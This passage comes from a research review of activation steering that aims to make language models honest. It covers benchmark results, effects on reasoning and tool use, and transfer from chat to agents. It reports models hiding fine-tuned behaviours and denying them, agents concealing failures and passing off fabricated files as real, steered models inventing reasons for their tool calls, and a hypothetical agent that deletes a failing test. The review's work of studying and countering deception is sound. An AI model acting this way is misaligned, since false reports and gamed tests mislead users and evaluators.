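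If the idea is right, all-token steering might also weaken instructions that the model should follow, such as a required output format. Herbster and colleagues ran their capability benchmarks only with all-token steering, so it's unclear from their results how much of the loss came from altering the prompt.

It would also mean that the headline honesty scores overstate what steering does for a model that hasn't been told to lie. An agent that hides its own mistake may have no instruction to lie in its context. AuditBench, a set of models fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour and deny it, comes closer to this case. An AI investigator that questioned these models discovered the behaviour 42–44% of the time without steering, and 83–91% of the time when it could sample answers under StTP or StMP. The dishonesty comes from the models' weights, so steering must do more than obscure an instruction.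 However, an investigator can tolerate damaged answers because it needs only a few revealing ones among many.

A second test used a Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which made it behave badly on unrelated questions too. The fine-tuning raised its share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Honesty steering, using a vector from the original model, lowered that share to 24.2% with StTP and 20.8% with StMP. It also raised the model's MASK score from 46.2% to 79.4% with StTP and 74.6% with StMP, above the 56.3% it scored before the fine-tuning.

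### Why other studies found weaker effects

Other work has found honesty steering less effective. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, which Wang, Treutlein and colleagues published on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in November 2025, compared techniques in five settings where models state things they believe to be false. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025* reports that fine-tuning and prompting did better than probes and steering vectors. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised honesty from 27% to 65%, according to *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary from the DAIR.AI Academy.

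Herbster and colleagues report that their steering removed about 60% of dishonest answers on MASK, compared with 15% for Wang and colleagues' steering. They attribute much of the gap to better training data for the vector and a more careful search for the right layer.

Their results support part of this explanation. Fixed-coefficient steering, the ordinary method, removed about half of the dishonest answers on MASK, so the new gated methods can't account for most of the difference. On AuditBench, the honesty-steering tool that came with the benchmark led to discovery only 35–39% of the time, no better than no steering. Herbster and colleagues more than doubled that rate on the same models, but they changed both the vector and how it was applied, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

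Choosing a good layer does not guarantee that steering will increase honesty. Góral and colleagues searched for the best layer and strength on part of MASK, but single-layer steering still lowered honesty in two of their Qwen models, from 27.0 to 24.4 and from 23.4 to 20.9. They took their vectors from the last token of a prompt, whereas Herbster and colleagues used the model's own complete answers. Herbster and colleagues' better results could be due to better data or to their much larger models.

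The kind of lie in the training data may also matter. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) found that white lies, malicious lies, lies by omission and lies by commission occupy separable regions of activation space, and that distinct steering directions control them, so a vector built from one kind may have little effect on another. Herbster and colleagues' scenarios covered omissions as well as false statements, which may have helped.

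Herbster and colleagues did not run an experiment that varied only the training data and kept the model, layer and steering strength the same. They also did not fine-tune a model for comparison. They reasonably explain why their steering outperformed earlier steering, but they haven't shown that it matches fine-tuning.

Direct comparisons of steering and fine-tuning disagree. Góral and colleagues fine-tuned two models towards the same honest and dishonest targets they had used to build their steering vectors. The steered models scored higher on MASK than the fine-tuned ones, with 38.0 against 28.2 for Llama-3.1-8B and 33.9 against 29.8 for Qwen-2.5-7B. In *Representation Tuning* (2024), training an honesty vector into the weights of Llama-2-13b-chat had a stronger effect than adding it during generation. Both experiments trained models towards a direction in activation space. Wang and colleagues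 instead trained on examples of honesty, which may be why fine-tuning did so well in their study.

Prompting has a more obvious weakness, because an instruction to be honest can fail when the model has also been told to deceive. In *Caught and Corrected*, Glover strictly ordered models to conceal a problem. Adding a request to answer honestly produced honest replies only 1–11% of the time. An anti-deception vector raised the rate of honest replies from at most 7% to 77–99%, and the replies remained coherent. This newsletter experiment measured disclosure and coherence, so it doesn't show whether the models lost knowledge or reasoning ability.

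### Spreading the push over many layers

Góral and colleagues' best method divides the push among the layers. Each layer ℓ has its own honesty direction and its own strength:

α_ℓ = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ²)

The steering strength follows a bell curve over the depth of the model. The curve's centre μ is near the middle layer, and σ sets how many layers on either side are steered substantially. Steering this way raised Llama-3.1-8B's MASK score from 20.8 to 38.0, compared with 33.3 for steering at the best single layer.

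To see whether the shape of the curve mattered, the researchers kept the total strength the same and distributed it in other ways:

| MASK honesty | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20.8 | 27.0 |
| Equal strength in a band around the best layer | 11.9 | 23.9 |
| Equal strength in every layer | 24.3 | 31.2 |
| Random strengths | 27.6 | 29.8 |
| Bell curve | 38.0 | 33.9 |

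The same total strength could thus nearly double Llama's honesty score or nearly halve it. A coefficient means little unless we know which layers it was applied to, and more steering does not always increase honesty, even at a fixed total strength.

The main results include no measure of fluency, knowledge or reasoning, so they don't show whether the bell curve also does less damage to these abilities. Spreading the steering across layers avoids one large change at a single layer, but it disturbs the input to many layers, and those disturbances can add up. The honesty scores may also be slightly inflated, because the researchers tuned their settings on a quarter of MASK and then reported averages over all of it.

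### Mathematics with a vector that suppresses doubt

Neither Herbster and colleagues nor Góral and colleagues report accuracy on mathematics or any other test that requires a long chain of reasoning with an honesty vector applied, though other researchers may have measured it. The closest result in the two papers is the MT-Bench score, which mixes reasoning with writing and general knowledge. Experiments with other vectors can at least show how steering damages reasoning.

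Models that reason in writing often stop to check their work, usually in a paragraph that begins "Wait". In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) built a vector that makes a model continue instead. The method uses one auxiliary model to describe an activation in words and another to turn a description back into an activation. Vitenko took 35 points in one solution where Qwen3-1.7B was about to start checking its work, and edited each description so that it predicted the next step of the solution. The average difference between the edited and original activations, scaled to length 1, is the direction N.

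The vector then acts only at paragraph breaks, once the model has written about 256 tokens:

h′ = h + α‖h‖N

Because of the factor ‖h‖, α is the length of the push relative to the activation. At α = 1 they are equally long.

| Test | Model | Unsteered accuracy | Change in points | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1,319 school problems | Qwen3-1.7B | 90.3% | −0.8 | 45.8% |
| MATH-500, harder problems | Qwen3-1.7B | 91.2% | −3.1 | 31.3% |
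| 128 competition problems | Qwen3-1.7B | 50.0% | −7.0 | 14.1% |
| 128 competition problems | Qwen3-8B | 72.7% | −3.2 | 11.1% |
| 128 competition problems | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.6% | −5.4 | 11.6% |
| 128 competition problems | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 83.4% | −5.6 | 22.5% |

The loss in accuracy depended heavily on difficulty. Within MATH-500, accuracy did not change on the easiest of the five levels and fell by 8.2 points on the hardest. Someone who tested this vector only on school problems would conclude that it was nearly harmless. Larger models did not reliably avoid the loss, although Vitenko tuned the steering strength separately for each size.

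Random vectors of the same strength changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +0.35 points on MATH-500 and an easy subset of GSM8K. The harm therefore depended on the vector's direction, since adding a random vector as long as the activation itself, only at paragraph breaks, had little effect. The natural explanation is that the steering vector removed checks that would have caught real errors, though Vitenko notes that the experiments do not separate this from other effects of steering.

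There is no obvious reason why an honesty vector would suppress checking. One built from admissions of past mistakes might even encourage it, which could make reasoning longer instead of less accurate. The size of the loss in this experiment is therefore a poor guide to the effect of honesty steering, but the pattern still matters because a vector can leave easy answers intact while removing the checking that hard problems require.

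Under strong steering, Qwen3-1.7B also switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at competition problems (α = 1), and the 235-billion-parameter model hit its token limit in 39% of attempts (α = 2), a sign of endless loops. Halving the strength on the small model reduced the loss on competition problems only from 7.0 to 5.6 points. If the loss grew with the square of α, as it should for weak steering, it would have fallen to less than 2 points. On 400 other MATH problems, halving the strength cut the loss from 3.1 to 1.6 points and kept most of the reduction in token use.

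Steered solutions that reached the correct answer still looked sound. In 200 pairs of correct MATH-500 solutions, a judge model accepted 83.5% of the steered ones and 85.0% of the unsteered ones as worked examples for a student. The comparison included only solutions with correct answers, so it could not detect the errors that lowered accuracy.

As in the comparisons of other traits, a prompt was a strong baseline. An instruction to solve problems concisely cut token use on GSM8K by 34.9% with almost no loss of accuracy. On the 322 problems that the model had not reliably solved before, the prompt raised accuracy by 2.6 points, while steering barely changed it.

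### Directions for confidence and truthfulness

Steering can also improve reasoning slightly if the push is small and aims at correct answers. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, pushed a model towards whichever next token it already favoured. Their method, USteer, scores the model's confidence at an intermediate layer as

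g(z) = (w · z)² / ‖z‖²

where z is the normalised activation and w is the output weight vector of the most likely token. The score is high when z points along w. At each step, the method computes the direction in which g rises fastest and moves the activation a distance α that way. The direction therefore changes with every token, unlike a fixed honesty vector.

On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.2% for Llama-3.2-1B and from 79.9% to 81.0% for Qwen-2.5-3B. The Qwen gain is 14 of the 1,319 problems. Llama's accuracy rose with α at first, then fell at 0.5, the highest value in that test. The best α also varied widely between tasks. For Llama, it was 0.3 on GSM8K but only 0.03 on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

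The same experiments included inference-time intervention (ITI) and TruthX, which are closer to honesty steering. Both use training examples to find a fixed direction for truthfulness and apply it at every step.

| Accuracy | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B, AQuA | Qwen-2.5-3B, GSM8K | Qwen-2.5-3B, AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.2% | 37.8% | 79.9% | 54.7% |
| ITI | 35.6% | 37.8% | 80.9% | 57.1% |
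| TruthX | 34.9% | 36.2% | 80.1% | 55.1% |
| USteer | 36.2% | 39.4% | 81.0% | 55.1% |

Liu and colleagues argue that steering along a fixed direction works poorly for reasoning, because the model's activations change as it works through a problem. Their results support this only weakly. They also tested ITI and TruthX on two more sets of commonsense questions, bringing the total to 16 comparisons with the unsteered models. Accuracy rose in 11, stayed the same in two and fell in three. The largest fall was 1.6 points on AQuA, or four of its 254 questions.

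These are the nearest available figures for reasoning under an honesty vector, and they are fairly reassuring, but they come from steering with a truthfulness direction. That direction separates true statements from false ones, so it may help a model find the right answer. An honesty vector should not help with algebra in the same way, because it separates frank reports from deflection. The answers were also short, with at most a few sentences of reasoning in the published examples.

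### When steering breaks generation

Reasoning can fail in worse ways than reaching the wrong answer. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) steered reasoning models on six behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and obedience to instructions hidden in data. They built difference-of-means vectors from the models' final answers and added them to every generated token. They counted any answer that did not follow the required format as a failure, so their measure is a closer parallel to a tool call than a coherence score is.

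On gpt-oss-20b, steering broke nearly all the answers for three of the six behaviours: refusal, hidden instructions and wealth-seeking. On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the researchers picked the strongest setting that broke fewer than 10% of answers. Perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, still rose in 9 of 12 cases, so the text was less natural even where the answers kept their format.

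The steering strengths they tried may partly explain this failure. They scaled each vector to the length of the average activation, then used multiples of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in either direction. At every token, even the weakest setting adds a vector half as long as a typical activation. Weaker steering might have changed the three behaviours on gpt-oss-20b without destroying the answers.

Kortukov and colleagues explain this differently. They argue that a vector built from finished answers captures signs that a behaviour has already happened, whereas a model in the middle of its reasoning has not yet settled on one. They trained probes on activations from intermediate sentences to predict what the model would eventually do, and the probes identified the more likely outcome 64–91% of the time. Probes trained only on final answers were much less accurate until late in the reasoning. Herbster and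 colleagues' honesty vector also comes from finished answers, so it may work better on an agent's final report than on the reasoning before it.

Their alternative, Future Probe Controlled Generation, has the model write several candidates for its next sentence and continue from the one a probe rates most likely to lead to the desired behaviour. It does not change the activations. On the DeepSeek model, this reduced sycophantic verdicts from 69.7% to 13.8%. Perplexity rose in only one of the 12 cases, but 8% of answers had the wrong format when the method reduced sycophancy, and 15% did when it increased it. The method also has to generate several sentences for each one it keeps, and this extra computation grows with every step of a long task. Herbster and colleagues' steering took about 61 milliseconds per token, the same as the unsteered model.

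## Tool use and task success under steering

No one seems to have published a test of how an honesty vector affects the accuracy of an agent's tool calls. The available evidence is indirect and comes mainly from experiments with vectors built to control tool use, mostly on single requests or short exchanges. In these experiments, a vector aimed at a tool decision could change the decision or break the format of the call, while random vectors of the same length had much less effect. Task scores are also hard to interpret, because an honest agent may score lower simply by refusing to deceive or by admitting that it failed.

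To use a tool, an agent has to decide whether to call one, choose the right one, supply its arguments, write the call in the required format and interpret the reply. Steering studies have measured fairly well whether agents call a tool and which one they choose. They have recorded format errors mostly as a side effect, and they have barely examined arguments or how a model interprets a tool's reply.

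### Whether to call a tool

In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) controlled how often five open-weight models called a tool. They ranked a few thousand questions by the probability that the model's reply would begin with the marker that opens a tool call. Their steering vector is the average activation for the highest-ranked questions minus the average for the lowest-ranked ones. They added it at every token, including those in the prompt.

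On Qwen3-4B, a steering coefficient of 2 raised the share of questions on which the model called a tool from 7% to 82%, and a coefficient of −2 reduced it to zero. With live web search, steering also raised accuracy on questions about obscure subjects from 0.29 to 0.56, with about 1.1 searches per question. Steering can therefore improve an agent's performance when it corrects a tendency that hurts accuracy, in this case answering from memory. The gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of questions, because the test questions came from the least popular tenth of the dataset, where the model is least likely to know the answer.

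Tool calls stayed well formed over most of the range of steering coefficients. At a coefficient of 3, Qwen3-4B began to write malformed calls in one of its three tool settings. Under strong steering, Gemma-4-E4B and gpt-oss-20b sometimes called tools that did not exist.

An honesty vector could unintentionally change the call rate if it overlaps with this direction, and a small overlap might be enough. As the coefficient α increased from −2 to 2, the log-probability that Qwen3-4B opens a call rose by about 30, or 7.4 per unit. A vector with a tenth of that effect would roughly double a small probability of calling a tool with each unit of α. This is only an illustration, since the overlap between the two directions is unknown, but an engineer could check for the problem with little effort by comparing call rates on ordinary requests with and without the honesty vector.

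### When fewer calls hurt

*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, measured how accuracy changes when steering suppresses tool calls. The models began each step with a heading such as "Reasoning", "Code" or "Search". The researchers subtracted the average activation at the start of a tool heading from the average at the start of a reasoning heading, and added the difference only where the model was about to write a new heading. This pushes the model towards more reasoning and away from the tool.

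The experiments covered five models in three domains. Math problems can often be solved without running code, Time questions need current information from a search, and Intention tasks require the model to ask the user for missing details.

| Model | Math: calls per task | Math: accuracy | Time: calls per task | Time: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.90 → 0.56 | 13.3% → 11.8% | 1.67 → 1.12 | 49% → 39% |
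| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.93 → 0.35 | 51.0% → 48.3% | 2.05 → 1.50 | 56% → 45% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 2.35 → 0.52 | 46.0% → 43.5% | 1.19 → 1.20 | 59% → 47% |
| Mistral-Small (24B) | 1.55 → 0.13 | 76.0% → 65.4% | 1.73 → 1.48 | 62% → 49% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.53 → 0.82 | 67.5% → 63.2% | 2.08 → 1.90 | 63% → 49% |

In Math, steering removed most of the tool calls, and four of the five models lost less than 5 points. In Time, every model lost at least 10 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that suppressing calls does little harm when the model already has enough information to answer, and more when it needs information from a lookup or a question.

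That explanation is sensible, but it doesn't fit all of their results. Mistral-Nemo searched as often as before in Time and still lost 12 points. They also tried the opposite intervention, which removes the part of each activation that lies along the vector. It increased tool calls in every model, yet Time accuracy fell by 9 to 15 points. In Intention, it made Llama-3.1-8B ask 4.20 questions per task instead of 3.77, but the first of two scores for recovering missing details fell from 54.8 to 15.5. Suppressing questions lowered that score almost as much, to 16.3.

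Missing tool calls can't fully explain the harm if extra calls do as much. Steering may have made the searches and questions worse, which a count of tool calls doesn't measure. The prompt may also be responsible, because Chen and colleagues describe a baseline that used a prompt from earlier work, while the steered models received a new one that required headings.

In a further test, Chen and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write its steps as JSON, a strict data format common in tool calls. A vector built from text with ordinary headings cut tool calls by 64% and left accuracy almost unchanged (33.0% before, 32.5% after). A vector built from JSON examples cut them by 73%, but accuracy fell to 1.0% because the model often wrote malformed JSON. This result covers one model and one domain, but it shows that two vectors for the same behaviour, at the same coefficient, can reduce accuracy by very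 different amounts. A test in one output format may therefore not predict the damage in another.

The group also compared several vectors of equal length on Llama-3.1-70B, using 200 Math problems. With a random vector, the model made 1.68 tool calls per problem and answered 74.0% correctly. With the steering vector, it made 0.24 calls per problem and answered 69.5% correctly. The model clearly made fewer calls with the steering vector, but the accuracy gap of nine problems is only weak evidence that this vector did more harm than the random one.

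### Which tool, and with which arguments

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered which tool a model calls. For each of 15 invented tools, they averaged the model's activations at the end of a few requests that needed that tool. To switch the call from one tool to another, they subtracted the first tool's average from the chosen tool's and added the difference once, before the model wrote anything. Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, this switched the call to the chosen tool in 56–78% of the 210 ordered pairs of tools. On a list of real programming interfaces, the rate was 23–37%.

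Random vectors of the same length switched at most three of the 210 pairs at any layer the researchers tested, so honesty steering should seldom change the choice of tool if its vector is unrelated to that choice. As the researchers steered more strongly from one tool towards the other, the activations moved smoothly, but the call changed all at once. An agent that still chooses correctly under moderate steering may therefore be close to choosing wrongly.

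When steering switched which tool was called, some models adapted their arguments to the new tool. For example, when it changed a weather lookup into a web search, the model searched for "weather in Tokyo". When it changed a translation into a calculation, the model asked the calculator to evaluate `translate('hello', 'fr')`, which is well formed but useless. A test that checks only the format of a call would accept both. Wu and colleagues also tried to steer the value of an argument directly and failed. Nobody seems to have measured how often steering for an unrelated trait makes a model supply the wrong path, date or number.

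Wu and colleagues replaced an agent's choice of tool with the one its activations most resembled on 20 airline customer-service tasks. This was their closest test to steering a model inside an agent loop, which they did not do. Task success changed by between −30 and +5 percentage points across five models. The sample is small, with each task worth 5 points, but the largest fall shows that poor tool choices can lower success over a whole task.

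Researchers have paid less attention to how steered agents read tool replies. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes an experiment that steers three models from the first tool reply onwards, along the difference between activations after corrupted replies and after correct ones. It measures accuracy and how often the model adopts the corrupted result. Both measures would also be useful for testing an honesty vector, because an agent can't report the truth about its work if it misreads what its tools return.

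### Reasons invented for a steered decision

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found in *Therefore I am. I Think* that when steering distorts an agent's decision about tool use, the agent's written reasoning often justifies the decision instead of catching the distortion. They studied two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Before either model had written any reasoning, a simple classifier could predict from its activations whether it would call a tool. The classifier's AUROC was above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

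The researchers built a difference-of-means vector from these early activations and used it to push models towards or away from a tool call. At the strongest setting, it reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction.

In one example, a user asked Qwen to play the song "Baby Shark", but its only tool was one for setting the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it could not play music. With steering, it still identified the mismatch between the request and the tool, but treated the tool as if it could play the song and set the volume to 100.

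Two judge models classified the steered reasoning. On one benchmark, they agreed on 58 of the 62 cases in which steering made Qwen call a tool it would not otherwise have called. In 53 of these, Qwen invented facts, default values or user wishes to support the call, and in the other five it acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it. When steering discouraged calls, the more common effect was hesitation. Even when Qwen still made its original call, its reasoning grew from 208 to 477 tokens on average. A success rate would not measure these extra tokens, which an agent would generate at every step.

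Given these results, written reasoning is a poor check on steering. If an honesty vector disturbed an agent's tool decisions, the agent might give false reasons for the bad ones, even though it was being steered toward honesty.

A control experiment by Esakkiraja and colleagues is more encouraging. They also steered with a vector for an unrelated decision: whether a statement in a logic test was true or false. This reversed no tool decisions in any model or benchmark. It may be the closest existing test of how a truth-related vector affects tool use. But it covers only whether to call a tool, and a vector for truth in logic problems may differ considerably from one built from admissions of past mistakes.

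### How small losses add up

If an agent has to complete 50 steps and each one succeeds independently with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability p⁵⁰. That is about 61% when p is 99%, and about 22% when p is 97%. These figures are hypothetical and don't measure steering, but they show why a loss of two percentage points per step could matter so much.

Real agents can also recover from errors. If an agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors, the chance of completing the task becomes

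P(success) = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))⁵⁰

| Success per step | No errors repaired | Half repaired | 80% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 78% | 90% |
| 97% | 22% | 47% | 74% |

If the agent repairs 80% of its errors, the same two-point drop in success per step lowers completion by 16 points instead of 39. But steering could also make the agent worse at noticing its errors. If success per step fell from 99% to 97% and the share of errors repaired fell from 80% to 50%, completion would drop from 90% to 47%.

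Some tool-call errors are easier for an agent to repair than others. A malformed call usually produces an error message, which can prompt the agent to retry. A well-formed call with the wrong argument may return a plausible reply, and the agent may carry on with false information. Retrying also helps less when the cause of the error persists. A fixed steering vector pushes every attempt in the same direction, so a model that wrote malformed JSON because of the vector will probably do so again.

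Small losses per step are also hard to detect. In a test of 100 single calls, an agent with 99% reliability would make about one error and an agent with 97% reliability about three, a difference that could easily be chance. A study would need roughly 760 calls in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Most of the experiments described here used 100 to 200 examples per condition, so they could find large effects but not losses of this size.

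### Damage and the price of honesty

A steered agent can fail at a task because steering damaged its ability to do the work, or because the agent gave up an advantage that depended on deception. An engineer would want to reduce the damage, but anyone who wants an honest agent has to accept losing the advantage.

A sales experiment in *Can LLMs Lie?* shows the second cost. A language model played a salesperson who knew a product's benefits and drawbacks, and another model played a buyer who had heard a rumour about one drawback. They talked for three rounds. One judge scored the seller's honesty by comparing its statements with the facts. A second judge saw only the conversation and scored how well the seller promoted the product.

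The researchers first varied the seller's instructions across 20 personas, from one told to sell at all costs to one that valued long-term relationships. More honest personas sold less. Steering towards honesty also raised honesty scores and lowered sales scores, but steered sellers generally scored higher on sales than sellers made equally honest by instructions alone.

The unsteered personas show how much honesty hurts a seller's results without any change to the model's activations. The steered sellers did better than those personas, which suggests that steering did not badly damage the sales pitch. The vector also reduced MMLU accuracy by only about two points, which is consistent with mild damage. However, the conversations were short and involved no tools, so they provide little evidence about longer work.

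Honesty does not always reduce sales. In the one conversation that the paper prints in full, a customer with sensitive skin asks about a bicycle helmet that causes severe allergic reactions in over 5% of users. The unsteered seller first tells the customer not to worry and later admits that the reactions can be life-threatening. The steered seller warns the customer immediately. With steering, the honesty score rises from 4 to 7 and the sales score from 3 to 4.

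The Among Us experiment is harder to interpret. When Herbster and colleagues steered the two impostors towards honesty, the crew's win rate rose from 49% to 95% with StTP and to 80% with the gentler StMP. But StTP also lowered the same Llama model's MMLU score by about 16 points, so some of the impostors' defeats may have come from poor play. Herbster and colleagues acknowledge this loss of capability in their results, which makes their broad conclusion that the methods restore good behaviour "while preserving coherence and capabilities" too strong for StTP on Llama.

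Two other results suggest that honesty still explains much of the change. On Llama, StMP lowered the MMLU score by only about 3 points but raised the crew's win rate by 31 points, compared with 46 for StTP. The crew's win rate also rose on Qwen3.6-27B, where StTP barely lowered the MMLU score. StTP's additional 15-point gain on Llama could come from more honesty or more damage, because StTP increased both more than StMP did. MMLU is also an imperfect measure of that damage, because exam knowledge doesn't determine how well a model plays.

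Steering the crew instead of the impostors would help to separate the effect of honesty from damage to the model's abilities. Crew members have little reason to lie, so honesty should hardly reduce their chances of winning. If the same vector made them lose more often, such damage would be the likely cause.

### When an honest report lowers the score

The price of honesty can also appear in ordinary work if an evaluator relies on the agent's own report. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, studied agents that conceal a failure from the user. They define this as a case where

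Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Here g is the user's goal, R is the agent's final report and τ is the full record of what the agent did. The function Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The inequality holds when the report indicates success but the record shows failure.

The researchers gave 11 models 200 tasks with an obstacle, such as a broken file reader or a document that did not exist. Nobody told the agents to lie. Agents that could not open the file they needed failed to report the problem in 62.5% of cases on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. When the document to download did not exist, agents made up a local file and passed it off as real in 45% of cases. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

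Such behaviour can distort a comparison. Suppose an evaluator sets 100 tasks, 40 of which are impossible because a tool is broken, and an unsteered agent completes 54 of the other 60 and admits failing the remaining six. Suppose it also falsely reports success on 25 of the 40 impossible tasks, which is close to the average rate that Guo and colleagues found for unreadable files.

| Agent | Tasks completed | False reports of success | Success according to reports |
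|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 54 | 25 | 79 |
| Steered: honest, undamaged | 54 | 0 | 54 |
| Steered: honest, damaged | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| Steered: no more honest, damaged | 42 | 25 | 67 |

An evaluator who trusts the reports would conclude that honesty steering lowered the undamaged agent's task success by 25 points, although the agent completed as many tasks as before. The evaluator would also prefer the damaged agent that still deceives to the undamaged agent that does not.

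Required output formats can make agents less likely to report failures. When Guo and colleagues stopped requiring a particular answer format, such as a choice from a list, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one DeepSeek model and from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi-k2. A strict format may leave no obvious place to report a problem. An honesty test for agents should therefore let them report that a task failed, or its results may reflect a restrictive format rather than dishonesty.

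### Controls that separate the two costs

The simplest control is a neutral task, in which the tools work, the agent has nothing to hide and deception would bring no advantage, such as repairing a program with a clear fault. If an honesty vector lowers success on such tasks, the loss is damage, because the agent had no dishonest gain to give up. Neutral tasks should use the same tools and run for as many steps as the tasks that tempt the agent to deceive, because a steering coefficient that is safe in a chat may still harm an agent's performance.

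Adding a random vector with the same norm as the honesty vector, at the same layer and tokens, shows how much harm comes from disturbing the activations at all. If the honesty vector does more harm on neutral tasks than several random vectors do, something about its direction is responsible. Random vectors changed few decisions in the tool experiments, so finding that one is harmless would not show that the honesty vector is harmless too. The honesty vector needs to be tested on the same tasks.

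Evaluators also need to score the true state of the task. They can run the repaired program, inspect the files or compare a database with the intended result, then score the agent's report separately against what they find. An unsteered agent instructed to be honest is a useful comparison, much as the honest personas were in the sales experiment. If both agents complete the same amount of work and lose the same amount of apparent success, the loss comes from honest reporting.

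A task-success score must measure whether the agent achieved the user's goal. If an agent deletes a failing test, the program may pass every remaining test. A steered agent that refuses to do this, and reports that it couldn't fix the fault, would score worse on an automatic test run even though neither agent repaired the program. The evaluator could avoid this by running a separate copy of the tests that the agent cannot change.

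## Whether a coefficient set in chat carries over to an agent

Engineers usually choose a steering coefficient by testing single chat answers, which takes little compute. Pinto (2026, *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*) tested whether the same coefficient has the same effect when the model works as an agent. When steered towards refusal, two of the four models needed a little over 60% of the chat coefficient to reach half of the full effect. Another model needed about 20% more than in chat, and the fourth showed no clear change.

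The vectors in these experiments control refusal, not honesty. The models have only 3 to 12 billion parameters, and most date from 2024. Pinto, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, chose the questions and decided what to claim, while an automated AI research loop planned, ran and scored the experiments. The loop recorded most of its predictions before it had the data, and several of those were wrong.

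### The same requests in chat and in a tool loop

Pinto built each refusal vector as a difference of means and added it at every token. The model received the same request both as a single chat turn and, in the agent condition, inside a ReAct scaffold, where it alternates between written reasoning, tool calls and the tools' replies. The tools were dummies with fixed replies. On most models, the scaffold added 144 tokens to the prompt, for example lengthening it from 44 to 188.

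Each model answered up to 200 requests at each coefficient and always chose its most likely next token. Another program discarded incoherent outputs and measured how often the model refused in the rest. Pinto required at least five coefficients in both conditions, with the largest at least four times the smallest, to locate a midpoint.

The conditions were not perfectly matched, because the chat prompt contained an instruction that encouraged compliance and the agent prompt did not. Without that instruction, a model might refuse more readily, which would lower the agent's half-effect dose for reasons unrelated to tools. In an earlier test on one model, the instruction had no clear effect and the scaffold's format had a clear one, but the test used only one coefficient.

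The episodes were also short. At the half-effect dose, at least 73% of Llama-3.1-8B's runs reached five turns, but the lowest such bound among the valid cases was only 4%. The experiment therefore shows how a tool-use format changes the effect of steering, but little about what happens after dozens of steps.

### Why one ratio is not enough

A dose-response curve shows how strongly a behaviour responds at each steering coefficient. Pinto fitted an S-shaped curve with four parameters, which is commonly written as

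r(α) = r₀ + (r∞ − r₀) / (1 + (m/α)ᵏ)

Here r₀ is the response without steering, r∞ is the level the response approaches under strong steering, and k sets the steepness. The midpoint m is the half-effect dose, or EC50, the value of α at which the response is halfway between r₀ and r∞. The simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues also predicts an S-shaped curve whose position depends on the context.

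A vector can have less effect in an agent than in chat for two reasons. The response curve may have shifted to the right, so that the agent needs a higher coefficient, or it may level off lower, so that no coefficient produces the full effect. In this invented example, all curves have k = 4 and the half-effect dose in chat is 20. One agent's half-effect dose is 30, and the other's is still 20 but its response never exceeds 33%.

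| Coefficient | Chat | Shifted agent | Weaker agent | Ratio to chat, shifted | Ratio to chat, weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 16.5% | 16.5% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 84% | 50% | 28% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 60 | 99% | 94% | 33% | 0.95 | 0.33 |

An engineer who tests only a coefficient of 20 can't tell the two agents apart, even though a higher coefficient would fix the first and help the second only a little.

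The first version of the paper, which Pinto posted in July 2026 under the title *Present but Rescaled*, reported a ratio of this kind:

T = effect in the agent / effect in chat

Pinto treated T as a constant for each model. The six values ranged from 0.43 to 2.00, so an agent scaffold seemed to double the effect of steering in one case and more than halve it in another.

In the revised version, Pinto rejected this measure. Only one of the 25 pairs of chat and agent sweeps in the old data had enough coefficients to locate both midpoints, so Pinto ran new sweeps and recalculated T from them. In all five cases tested, T was above 1 at some coefficients and below 1 at others. It ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.84 to 10.05 for Qwen2.5-7B. Whether a model is labelled as one that "amplifies steering" therefore depends on the coefficient at which T is measured.

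T can also be close to 1, which suggests that the chat setting carried over almost perfectly, even when the half-effect dose has shifted. The half-effect doses for Llama and Qwen2.5-7B moved in opposite directions, yet T was 1.00 for Llama at a coefficient of 9 and 1.04 for Qwen2.5-7B at 53. Pinto found this pair by searching 80 comparisons, nine of which had overlapping intervals, so such coincidences may be uncommon.

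### How far the half-effect dose moved

These are the results for vectors that push the model towards refusing:

| Model | Half-effect dose, chat | Half-effect dose, agent | Agent as share of chat | Shift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | 121% | +1.01 (0.78 to 1.27) |
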